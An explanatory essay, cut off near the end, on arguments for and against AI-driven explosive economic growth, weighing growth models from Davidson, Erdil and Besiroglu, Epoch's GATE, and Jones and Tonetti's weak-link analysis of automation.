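# Objections to explosive economic growth from AI, and the physical assumptions behind them

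## What explosive growth means and how it is measured

Researchers on artificial intelligence use "explosive economic growth" to mean growth in world output of 30% a year or more, about ten times today's rate. Some expect it to follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do all the mental work people do, including controlling robots. Machines could then perform every task in production, known as full automation, and the number of human workers would no longer limit how much an economy can make. Critics answer that no such growth is visible yet, that an industrial economy cannot copy itself so fast, that more intelligence brings diminishing returns, and that energy, materials, construction and politics hold growth back.

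The dispute mixes claims about how full automation would affect growth with claims about whether and when it will happen. Someone can accept that a fully automated economy would double every year and still think that full automation is a century away, so it helps to ask which kind of claim a forecast depends on.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the finished goods and services a country produces in a year, and gross world product is the same total for the whole world. Because prices change from year to year, statisticians also calculate real GDP, which is adjusted for inflation. Growth rates in this debate nearly always refer to real GDP.

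The growth rate, g, is the fraction by which one year's real output exceeds the last. Growth compounds, so an economy with a constant growth rate doubles at regular intervals, and the length of the interval is

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 3% a year, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30% it doubles in about 2.6 years, and at 100% in one.

Some calculations in this field give a continuous growth rate instead of an annual one. A continuous rate r compounds at every instant, so output multiplies by e^r over a year, where e is about 2.718. The matching annual rate is e^r − 1, and the doubling time is ln 2 / r. The two rates are nearly equal when growth is slow (3% a year is a continuous rate of 0.0296), but the gap widens as growth speeds up. *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, an analysis of how fast a fully automated economy could reproduce its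 own machinery, arrives at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year on one set of assumptions. That is annual growth of about 80% and a doubling time of 1.2 years. With factories running every hour of the week, the same calculation gives 0.95, which is annual growth of nearly 160% and a doubling time of about nine months.

| Annual growth | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
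| 0.3% | 0.003 | 231 years | 1.03 times |
| 3% | 0.030 | 23 years | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 0.095 | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 30% | 0.262 | 2.6 years | 14 times |
| 80% | 0.588 | 1.2 years | 357 times |
| 100% | 0.693 | 1 year | 1,024 times |

### The 30% threshold

The threshold comes from *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Tom Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had drafted a forecast that put the chance of "transformative AI" by 2100 at about 80%, defining it as AI that drives world output to grow by roughly 20 to 30% a year. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong grounds for dismissing a figure like that. He took the top of Cotra's range as his definition of explosive growth and asked how plausible it was that gross world product would grow by more than 30% a year at some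 point before 2100. In a companion post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), he wrote that output has doubled every 20 to 30 years since 1900 and would double every two to three years under explosive growth.

The 30% threshold is a round number with no special significance in economic theory. A world economy growing by 20% a year would fall below it but would still double in under four years, which has never happened.

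*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) tightens the definition by requiring inflation-adjusted world output in a year to exceed 130% of its highest level in any previous year. This excludes recoveries. An economy that loses 40% of its output in a war and then grows by 50% the next year is still at only 90% of its old peak. The paper defines output as what statistical agencies would measure under conditions at least as good as in today's rich countries, with new kinds of product included. Both definitions refer to total output, not output per person.

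### Growth over the long run

For most of history, the world economy grew too slowly for anyone to notice within their lifetime. In the data series that Davidson takes from his colleague David Roodman, world growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. At those rates, the economy doubles in about 2,300 years, 230 years and 23 years. The first tenfold increase in growth took some 6,400 years, and the second, which included the Industrial Revolution near its end, took about 500. If the pattern continued, growth would rise tenfold again, from 3% to 30%, within a few decades. The curve that Roodman fitted to the series reaches infinite output by 2047. That is impossible, so the curve must fail at some point, but how far growth would rise before then is an open question.

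Davidson himself calls the ancient data highly uncertain, and even economists who accept the numbers disagree about the shape of the growth curve. One view is that growth sped up more or less smoothly for thousands of years, because larger populations produced more ideas, which in turn made it possible to feed more people. Most papers on very long-run growth instead describe a single shift to faster growth around the Industrial Revolution, with no general tendency to accelerate before or after it.

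The evidence is thin on both sides. In 1993, Michael Kremer compared five regions that had developed in isolation and found that their ranking by technology in 1500 exactly matched their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, as the smooth account predicts. But that is only five data points, and Davidson notes that Eurasia may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia. Evidence against the smooth account comes from Roodman's own model, which assumes it but underestimates how fast growth rose around the Industrial Revolution. The single-step reading gives less reason to expect a further acceleration but does not rule one out. Anyone who holds it still has to explain why steps happened in the past but will not happen again.

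After 1900 the acceleration stopped. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with the Great Depression as the only major interruption, and Davidson sees no sign of this growth speeding up. If anything, it has slowed over the last two decades. Growth has been less steady in other rich countries, but their growth rates have also been flat or falling over the past fifty years.

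World output grows somewhat faster than output per person in the leading countries because the population grows and because poorer countries catch up. Catch-up growth is the fastest sustained growth that large economies have achieved. Japan in the 1950s and 1960s, and later South Korea, Taiwan and China, grew by roughly 8 to 10% a year for long periods, which doubles output every seven to nine years. They did it largely by adopting machines and methods that already existed elsewhere, which a country already at the technological frontier cannot do. Their growth was still only about a third of the explosive threshold.

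### Growth in GDP and growth in physical output

GDP weights goods and services by their prices, so it can diverge from the quantity of physical things an economy makes, such as machines, factories, steel or electricity. Suppose manufactured goods account for a fifth of an economy's output and services for the rest. If the production of goods doubles in a year while services stay flat, GDP at the first year's prices rises by 20%. That falls short of explosive growth, although the factories are making twice as much. If the greater supply then pushes the price of goods down faster than their quantity rises, their share of GDP shrinks and the next doubling adds less. GDP can also grow faster than physical production, since better software or medicine raises real GDP with hardly any extra steel.

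Estimates of the AI industry's growth can differ more than tenfold depending on the measure used. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, estimate that US spending on computing for AI grew by over 140% a year in 2024 and 2025. Raw computing capacity grew by over 200% a year, since each dollar bought more of it. AI output adjusted for quality grew by over 2,000% a year, an estimate based on the falling price of a given level of AI performance and the pace of improvement in algorithms.

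Several of the boldest forecasts concern only physical output. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. He declines to convert the result into GDP because such growth would radically change the prices that any conversion relies on. He also thinks physical output is a better guide to what matters, including military power and material abundance. His reason for not converting is a good one, but it means his figure can't be compared directly with Davidson's 30%, which is a threshold for GDP growth. A critic who expects slow-growing services to hold down GDP growth and an engineer who expects the number of factories to double every year could both be right.

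Technological progress is distinct from both. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of technological development into years or months. It treats rapid industrial expansion as a separate development with its own argument. New designs can accumulate faster than anyone builds them, and an economy can also expand without new designs by building many more copies of existing products.

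### Labour, capital, technology and accumulable inputs

Economists explain output by its inputs. Labour is the work people do. Capital is the lasting equipment they use, such as machines, buildings, power lines and computers. Technology is the knowledge of how to turn labour and capital into products. Statisticians cannot observe technology directly, so they calculate how much growth comes from added labour and capital and call the remainder total factor productivity. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis breaks down American growth in this way and finds that growth in capital accounts for the largest share over the long term (BEA, 2026).

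However, capital alone cannot keep an economy growing, because it has diminishing returns. Davidson explains that if a country keeps adding machines while its workforce and technology stay the same, the workers eventually have as many machines as they can use, and another one adds very little output. This is the main reason rich countries do not reach 30% growth just by investing more.

What matters for the argument about AI is whether an input is *accumulable*, which means that higher output leads to more of it. Capital is the standard example. Growth models usually describe it with the equation

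dK/dt = sY − δK

Here K is the stock of capital, Y is output, s is the share of output that goes into new capital, and δ is the share of the existing stock that wears out each year. The more an economy produces, the more it can invest in new machines, which raise production again. But investment can't add much to the supply of land.

While food was scarce, higher output allowed more people to survive, so labour was in effect accumulable. Davidson dates the end of this to around 1880, when birth rates in the industrial countries began to fall although incomes were rising. From then on, extra output made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous. AI and robots that could stand in for workers would make labour accumulable again, because they are machines and an economy can use its output to build more of them. The case for explosive growth starts from this possibility.

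### The four objections

The following sections examine objections from *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, a 2024 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours. Shulman, an independent researcher who has worked on these questions for about twenty years, argued that after full automation the world economy could double in well under a year. He thought it more likely than not that a transition of this general kind would clearly begin within two decades. The host, Rob Wiblin, then put the objections to him one at a time.

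Wiblin says that the world economy doubles every 15 years today and grows by about 5% a year. The two figures are consistent, but real growth has been nearer 3%, which gives a doubling time of about 23 years. Shulman's "a couple of decades", from the same interview, is closer. Wiblin's figures therefore understate the proposed acceleration. An economy that doubled every year would be doubling about 23 times as fast as today's, not 15.

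Wiblin's four main objections were these:

- If AI is going to transform the economy in the 2030s or 2040s, growth should already be rising. Over the last fifty years it has been flat or declining.
- In nature, bigger and more complicated organisms take longer to reproduce. An economy that makes things as intricate as computer chips might need years to copy itself, where Shulman speaks of months.
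- Greater intelligence may bring sharply declining returns. A mind far larger than a human one might still forecast the distant future badly, because events are chaotic.
- The amount of construction seems out of reach. Wiblin pictured thousands of nuclear power plants going up every couple of months, in a world that by his rough guess struggles to build a dozen a year and often forbids building altogether.

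Wiblin raised two further doubts. People who are getting rich bewilderingly fast might choose to slow down for safety, which bears on whether governments would allow so much building. Listeners may also find the whole story too weird to be likely.

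## The case that full automation would make growth explosive

Because capital has diminishing returns, investors eventually stop adding machines. Carl Shulman told 80,000 Hours that investors keep building until the return falls to perhaps 2% a year, when many people would rather spend their money than save it.

A standard formula shows how strong this brake is:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Y is output, L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. With technology and the workforce fixed, doubling the number of machines raises output by only 23%, and multiplying it by ten only doubles output. If the number of workers doubles along with the machines, output doubles too, because the country can run a second copy of everything it has.

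If AI and robots made it possible to accumulate labour the way we accumulate capital, the supply of labour would no longer hold back growth. This is the core of the case that Shulman, Tom Davidson, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu all make.

### A simple model of growth after full automation

Leave aside land and other natural resources for now. In a fully automated economy, everything else that production needs is some form of capital. If output stays in a fixed proportion to capital, three numbers determine how fast the economy grows:

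growth rate = s × (Y/K) − δ

This is the earlier equation for capital, divided by K. Y/K is the yearly output per unit of capital, s is again the share of output reinvested, and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year.

Suppose, in round numbers, that capital is worth three times a year's output and 5% of it wears out annually. If the economy reinvests a quarter of its output, it grows by 0.25 × 1/3 − 0.05, or about 3% a year. If it reinvests everything, it grows by about 28%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock in 2019 at $70 trillion and GDP at $20 trillion, a ratio of 3.5, which lowers the maximum growth rate to 24%.

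With the same numbers, if today's economy doubled its capital without gaining workers or better technology, capital would be worth nearly five times output. Reinvesting a quarter of output would then barely replace the capital that wore out, and growth would drop from about 3% to almost nothing. The automated economy, by contrast, would still grow by 3% however many times its capital doubled.

But 3% is no faster than growth today. Full automation removes what slows growth, but doesn't make growth explosive by itself. The economy must also reinvest more, get more output from each unit of capital, or both.

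Shulman expects people to reinvest more because the returns would be much higher. With no wages to pay, the owners of capital in the example would earn 28% a year after accounting for wear. Many people who won't save for a 2% return would save for that, and those who did would soon have much more to invest. They would still consume some of their income, so 28% is a ceiling on the growth rate.

### The cost of a digital worker

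Erdil and Besiroglu expect the larger change to come from output per unit of capital. They start from the labour and capital formula above, hold technology constant, and let the economy buy AI workers with its output. To price an AI worker, they use researcher Joseph Carlsmith's best guess that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second. They estimate that this much computing power costs about $15,000 at 2023 chip prices.

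If a $15,000 machine could do the work of an average American employee, their formula implies that each dollar of capital would yield about $1.50 of output a year, compared with less than 30 cents in the United States today. If the machines never wore out, reinvesting 20% of output would be enough for 30% annual growth, and many Western countries have saved that much. If 30% of the machines wore out each year, the economy would have to reinvest 40%, which some East Asian countries have done.

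The result depends heavily on the price of an AI worker. Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain is 10^16 calculations a second, which makes each worker ten times as expensive. If the economy reinvests 20% of its output, the same formula then gives growth of only 6%, even before subtracting depreciation.

The argument depends as much on cheap robots as on cheap computing. The $15,000 covers only computing, and the paper puts the price of an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding at around $100,000. Adding one robot per worker at that price would cut growth to about 7%. But many jobs need no robot, and Erdil and Besiroglu expect robot prices to fall as production expands. They also note that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every two and a half years. The argument is therefore stronger if full automation arrives in twenty years than if it had arrived in 2023.

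### Why research makes the growth rate itself rise

The argument so far has assumed that technology stays fixed. In a 2023 debate with the economist Matt Clancy, Besiroglu explained how research raises output further (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). Any number of people can use an idea without using it up. Twice as many workers and machines can double output by copying what already exists, but some of them can also do research, and the whole economy can use what they discover, so output more than doubles. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

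In the past, this feedback depended on population growth, which biology limits to a few per cent a year. With AI researchers, it could depend on investment instead. More output would pay for more research, which would raise the output from the same machines and so pay for still more research.

The strength of the feedback depends on the returns to research. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that each doubling of research effort eventually improves technology by about 25%. The table below adds this effect to the simple model, with a quarter of output reinvested throughout. It assumes that research effort grows at the same rate as the machine stock and that technology responds immediately. A delay would slow the acceleration.

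| Machine stock (start = 1) | Yearly output per unit of capital | Growth of the machine stock | Years until it doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 3% | 16 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 5% | 11 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 8% | 7 |
| 8 | 0.65 | 11% | 5 |
| 16 | 0.81 | 15% | 4 |
| 32 | 1.01 | 20% | 3 |
| 64 | 1.26 | 27% | 2 |

Output grows about a third faster than the machine stock because the technology also improves. On these assumptions, output growth passes 30% a year about 43 years after full automation, or about eight years after if the economy reinvests half its output instead of a quarter.

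Each doubling takes less time than the one before. Once growth is fast enough for wear to matter little, each takes about 80% as long as the last. Infinitely many such intervals add up to a finite length of time, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … adds up to 1, so output in the table's model reaches infinity after about 57 years. Erdil and Besiroglu derive the general rule. If doubling every input multiplies output by 2^d, then output changes according to

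dY/dt ∝ Y^(2 − 1/d)

When d is 1, output grows exponentially, with a constant doubling time. When d is greater than 1, output becomes infinite in a finite time.

Nobody takes that date literally. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that some shortage of resources must eventually stop growth from rising, and Shulman says the same of natural resources. They claim that growth would accelerate past 30% a year before something the model leaves out stopped the acceleration.

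Not every model of full automation produces this acceleration. *We Won't Be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI can do all work, including science, given enough computing power. In its model, output eventually grows at the same rate as computing power. Automated science can sustain exponential growth even while the human population shrinks, but growth never accelerates without limit. This differs from Erdil and Besiroglu's result largely because Restrepo takes the path of computing power as given, whereas they let the economy use its growing output to buy more of it. Restrepo therefore shows that full automation does not lead to runaway growth without that feedback, but his result is little help in estimating how strong the feedback would be.

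### How Erdil and Besiroglu test nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu identify three drivers of explosive growth: increasing returns from research, a digital workforce that can expand quickly, and a one-off jump in output as machines take over existing tasks. The jump could happen even if people still did some of the work. In one of their examples, output rises a hundredfold even though people remain necessary for 10% of tasks and the goods from automated tasks are poor substitutes for the goods people make. If that increase took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year, though it would slow afterwards.

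They call this the least robust of the three arguments. The calculation assumes unlimited machine labour on the automated tasks, but they estimate that all the world's computers in 2023 could have run at most 100 million human-level workers. The transition could also take too long for growth to reach 30% in any year.

The paper then considers nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen. For each, it assesses how severe the obstacle would have to be to keep growth below 30% and whether the evidence makes that plausible, then judges how likely the obstacle is to block explosive growth.

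| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Regulation slows AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs cannot grow fast enough | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads slowly | 10–33% |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% |
| Research proves harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services from other people | 1–10% |
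| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | 1–10% |
| Fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

Their treatment of scarce inputs shows how they reach these figures. Growth has risen about 30-fold since the agricultural era, and one major new bottleneck appeared in that time, the limit on human population growth. They apply a simple statistical rule to this record and get a 40% chance that another bottleneck will appear before growth rises tenfold. They then lower the estimate, partly because a growing digital workforce could drive explosive growth for a while even if some other input eventually ran short. The 40% is hardly more than a guess, because it extrapolates from a single case.

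Each of the nine objections looks unlikely to succeed on its own, but if they were independent, the ranges in the table would imply a 43% to 91% chance that at least one blocks explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that they are not independent. For example, if AI were very good at solving problems, it would help to overcome several obstacles at once. The chance that at least one blocks growth is therefore lower than the simple calculation suggests.

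They conclude that if AGI arrives this century, explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, which means 33 to 66% on their scale. They consider anything below 20% unreasonably low. The paper's introduction words the estimate as if it also covered the chance of widespread automation, but its arguments support only the conditional claim. By their account, Davidson's conditional estimate in 2021 was a tentative 30%.

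Besiroglu was more confident in the 2023 debate. He gave a 65% chance that growth would rise at least tenfold and stay there for a decade or more if AI could do most or all human tasks. Clancy agreed with him about what the growth models predict but put the chance at 10 to 20%. One of his reasons was that every economic model leaves out things that matter little under the conditions it was built to explain. Some of those omissions might matter a great deal at ten times the usual growth rate, and nobody knows which. Besiroglu replied that growth has accelerated by roughly this much before, so the possibility should be judged on its merits. Erdil and Besiroglu also cite the difficulty of extrapolating models to such unfamiliar conditions as a reason against high confidence.

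### Epoch AI's simulations

Erdil and Besiroglu wrote their review at Epoch AI, an organisation that researches trends in AI. In 2025, Epoch released a larger model called GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). It simulates how investment in chips and software lets AI take over more tasks, how this raises output, and how the economy divides that output between consumption and further investment.

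In *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), Andrei Potlogea, an economist at the University of Edinburgh, and Epoch's Anson Ho described how the model's results changed their minds. They had expected explosive growth, since the model treats AI labour as something investment can expand, but it arrived surprisingly early. On the default settings, growth could exceed 20% a year once AI could do 30% of economically useful tasks, and it passed 30% a year when AI could do roughly 50 to 70%. They had expected the remaining human tasks to hold growth back much more.

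They then added three obstacles to slow the model down:

- AI developers capture only part of the value they create, so they invest less.
- Investors doubt how far automation can go. In these runs they see a 50% chance that it will never get past 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over cannot move to other tasks.

With all three in place, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, and it still became explosive at around full automation. Potlogea and Ho concluded that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of circumstances than they had thought. They now find it hard to justify being nearly certain that it won't happen, though they also reject near-certainty that it will.

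The simulations are better evidence about the obstacles than about timing. Potlogea and Ho themselves consider the default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. The model also puts the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, 50 times the $500 billion committed to OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. This gap is serious because investment drives growth in GATE. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons for it, such as expected regulation and doubts about the cost of robots, but cannot say which matters most. The model omits robot manufacturing and the time businesses take to adopt new technology, both of which would slow growth. It also omits general technological progress outside AI, which would speed growth up.

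GATE tests how much several plausible obstacles would weaken the basic argument's result, and they weakened it less than GATE's builders expected. It doesn't independently confirm the argument, because it starts from the same assumption that investment can expand the workforce.

### Does the result depend on exact parameter values?

*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, is one of the most detailed criticisms and responds directly to Davidson and to Erdil and Besiroglu. It accepts that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically for a time, but doubts that growth will ever stay at 30% a year. Its main objection is that the models' long-run predictions depend on how much output rises when all accumulable inputs double. If output exactly doubles, growth can continue at a steady rate forever. If output less than doubles, growth eventually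 fades, and if it more than doubles, growth accelerates without limit. The paper therefore sees explosive growth as a trivial consequence of choosing parameters that make output more than double.

Erdil and Besiroglu had partly addressed this in their paper. Research can make up for diminishing returns elsewhere, so growth accelerates whenever d + r is greater than 1, where d now measures how output responds to more machines with technology held fixed, and r is the returns to research. With Bloom's estimate of 0.32 for r, growth accelerates for any d above about 0.68. At that level, doubling the machines would raise output by only 60%. Erdil and Besiroglu expect d to be close to 1, since a second copy of every factory and its workforce should produce as much as the first.

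The Foundation for American Innovation piece acknowledges the 0.68 figure but predicts that returns to research will decline, with r drifting towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. It adds that increasing returns in one firm or city need not carry over to the whole economy. A pizzeria may keep getting better at making pizza, but people eventually want hamburgers, and its improvements may not help make those. If r did fall to zero, the range that Erdil and Besiroglu rely on would disappear.

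Even then, growth could be explosive for a long time, because the knife edge concerns only the very long run. Suppose technology doesn't improve and d is 0.9, slightly below the knife edge. Each doubling of the machine stock then lowers output per machine by about 7%, so the stock can grow a thousandfold before output per machine falls by half. If cheap digital workers initially raised growth to 60% a year, the economy would become hundreds of times larger before growth slowed to 30% or less. For the critic to be right about that period, digital workers would have to be expensive or some other input would have to run short early on.

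The critic's objection about demand is harder to answer with the model. People remain the final consumers, and even a very rich person has only 24 hours a day to enjoy things. If the owners of capital spent all their income on more capital, the Foundation for American Innovation piece argues, production would outrun consumption and profits would collapse. This is a problem for the simple model's 28% growth rate, which requires everyone to reinvest everything. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that raising each person's consumption many times over is harder than supplying a larger population with more of the same. But they note that bringing everyone up to the living standard of the richest people in their country would multiply GDP many times without any new technology. They add that energy use, chip production and military strength could grow explosively even if consumer demand held back GDP.

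## The economists' case that growth will rise only modestly

Several prominent economists who expect modest growth agree that full automation could make growth explosive. They expect growth to be modest in the decades before then, when machines do most tasks and people still do the rest. If production needs every task, the tasks that improve slowly limit growth across the whole economy, however good machines become at the others. Economists call these slow-improving tasks weak links or bottlenecks.

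### Baumol's cost disease

The economist William Baumol described the underlying mechanism, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, in the 1960s. Suppose productivity rises quickly in one industry and slowly in another, and people want the products of both. The fast industry's products become cheap, and its share of spending shrinks. The slow industry has to match the wages workers could earn elsewhere, so its products become relatively expensive and its share grows. Growth in the whole economy then depends increasingly on the slow industry.

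Agriculture is the classic case. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate from official data that productivity in American farming rose by 3.3% a year between 1950 and 2021, compared with 1.2% for private business as a whole. By 2021, farms produced about ten times as much from the same labour and equipment as in 1950. People did not want ten times as much food, so it became cheaper and households spent a smaller share of their income on it. Workers moved into jobs such as teaching and nursing, where productivity rises slowly.

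Suppose farming makes up half of an economy and its productivity rises by 4% a year, while nothing else improves. Productivity in the whole economy then rises by 2% a year. Once farming has shrunk to 2% of the economy, the same 4% improvement adds only 0.08% a year. In slides from 2025, the Stanford economist Charles Jones sums up Baumol's point by saying that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve" (Jones, 2025).

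Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019) applied this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter that first circulated in 2017. They showed that growth can stay steady even when machines have taken over nearly all production. Each newly automated task gives machines a larger role, but the tasks they already do become cheaper and take a smaller share of spending, and these two effects can cancel out. Likewise, if AI does most of the work of research but one essential step stays slow, that step can prevent explosive growth.

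Computers have followed the same path as farming. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s. Yet Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti find that computers' share of American business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% today. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Jones (2026) attributes this to the tasks that still need people. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

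### The weak-link formula

How much a weak link matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If the elasticity is 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task makes total output unlimited, but if it is below 1, the scarce tasks limit total output however abundant the others become.

The arithmetic is simplest when the elasticity is 0.5. Let s be the share of tasks that AI improves. If the economy gets *a* times as much of those tasks done as before, and *b* times as much of the others, output multiplies by

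1 / (s/a + (1 − s)/b)

Suppose AI makes its share of tasks unlimited and the others don't change. Then s/a shrinks to zero, b stays at 1, and output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − s)

If AI can supply unlimited amounts of half of the tasks, output doubles. Output rises tenfold if the share is 90% and a hundredfold if it is 99%. It has no limit only if AI can do this for every task.

The share s is the fraction of the economy's spending that now goes to the tasks in question, so it may be small even for a long list of tasks if they are cheap. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. With an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited free software would therefore make the country about 2% richer.

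For other elasticities, written σ, Jones and Tonetti derive the general rule

gain in output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

They use 0.3 for σ. In one of their examples, AI makes half of all paid labour unlimited. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, so s is about a third, and the formula gives a gain of about 19%. This gain would be large but would happen only once, and spread over ten years it would add less than two percentage points to annual growth.

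Jones and Tonetti base their choice of 0.3 on studies of how easily machines replace workers. A review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and two recent papers put the figure between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these numbers as upper limits because the estimates include cases where a firm hands a whole task over to machines, which makes substitution look easier. However, all the estimates come from economies in which many tasks still needed a person. They show that more machines are a poor replacement for workers at tasks machines can't do, but not how well an AI that could do those tasks would replace the workers.

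The formula also understates the ceiling because it keeps the amount of work on the remaining tasks fixed, although AI would free many people to do that work. If people originally did every task and were equally good at all of them, the whole workforce could move to the tasks that AI couldn't do. Jones and Tonetti include this movement of workers in their full model but not in the simple formula. The last column below adds this effect for an elasticity of 0.5.

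| Share of tasks made unlimited | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 0.5, displaced workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 2.3 times |
| 50% | 1.3 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 2.7 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 7 times | 100 times | 10,000 times |
| 100% | no limit | no limit | no limit |

In practice the gain from moving workers would be smaller. Machines already do many tasks, so automating those further frees nobody, and displaced workers may be poorly suited to the remaining jobs, as an accountant might be to electrical work. Still, the column helps to explain how Erdil and Besiroglu could describe a hundredfold rise in output with people still needed for a tenth of the tasks. Weak links limit output, but the limit can be high enough to allow years of very fast growth before output reaches it. Whether that growth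 is explosive depends on how quickly automation proceeds.

### What past automation implies about the future

Jones and Tonetti try to estimate that speed from history. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines when machines become cheaper. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards because the machine improves faster than a person would.

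The model needs a measure of how much work machines had taken over at different dates, but no official statistics provide one. Jones and Tonetti therefore asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had automated each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines had automated 33% of tasks in American private business by 1950 and 81% by 2023. On average, they took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

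Combining this with official data on output, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did. Past growth also depended on machines taking over one weak link after another. If machines had improved just as quickly but taken over no new tasks after 1950, the economy would have lost 87% of its productivity growth since then.

The growth projection assumes that higher output funds more research, which improves machines and so leads to more automation. The case for explosive growth relies on the same feedback. One version of the projection assumes that automation continues as it has in private business. The other assumes that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people.

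| | Automation continues as before | The whole economy automates like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start | 2% a year | 4.2% a year |
| Later growth | 2.5% a year by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income per person | 13% above the old trend in 2060 | infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people |

These figures come from the March 2026 draft. Two months earlier, Jones and Tonetti had projected that output would be 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above it by 2060 if automation continued as before. In slides from May 2026, Jones also updated the faster scenario, calling it "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. In that version, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post that criticises Jones's work.

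The faster scenario in the economists' model produces double-digit growth around 2040. In Jones's summary, growth could explode, "but slowly". The scenario isn't a forecast, and it starts with growth at twice the current rate. But it shows that weak links keep growth at 4 or 5% only if automation is also slow.

The distant future is much less certain than the next few decades. In this model, growth eventually explodes if a measure of feedback is above 1. Jones and Tonetti estimate it as 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for the computer industry. By their approximate formula, an automation rate of 2% a year instead of 1.7% would push the private business figure above 1, where it was in the January draft. Even at 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but so gradually that the change would hardly show for decades.

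The estimates from ChatGPT are the least reliable part of the work. Jones and Tonetti call this measurement "heroic", and they test the effect of halving the automation rate that ChatGPT reported. The lead of machines over people in private business then falls from 3.6 points a year to as little as 0.1. Their general conclusion that output depends on its slowest tasks would still hold if the estimates were that far off, but their account of how much past growth came from automation might not.

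### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5%

Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI could push growth to 10 or 15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher there, tells people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) reply that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and that 4 to 5% is a more reasonable baseline.

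The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are not sceptical about the technology. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving explosively, and they show that an ordinary textbook model can produce explosive growth with innocuous-looking numbers. In their view, such a model needs five assumptions, and all of them have to hold:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the goods and services that AI automates, rather than on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
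- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the economic value.
- AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The second assumption is Baumol's argument again. If AI makes software and legal advice almost free while people still want human carers, spending shifts towards care, and growth in the automated industries adds less to overall growth.

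The fifth assumption isn't always necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, sufficiently cheap digital workers produced growth of 30% a year without any improvement in technology. The assumptions also aren't independent, since the same AI that spread through the economy would probably speed up research too. Moll and Imas's case depends mostly on the first two assumptions.

Moll and Imas also suggest thinking about how rich people will be instead of how fast the economy will grow. An economy that is twice as rich in 15 years has grown by only 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make it ten times as rich in the same period and a hundred times as rich after 30 years. Moll and Imas think most people would give lower growth forecasts if asked this way. They may be right, and the exercise is a useful check on loose talk about double-digit growth. But those forecasts would only be evidence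 about people's intuitions, and an economy with cheap digital workers could still become ten times as rich in 15 years.

The two have also bet money that growth in American output per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. The bet tests the claim that the economy will very soon double every year or two. It does little to test whether growth will be 4 to 5%, because they would also win if growth rose to 14%.

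### The lowest estimates

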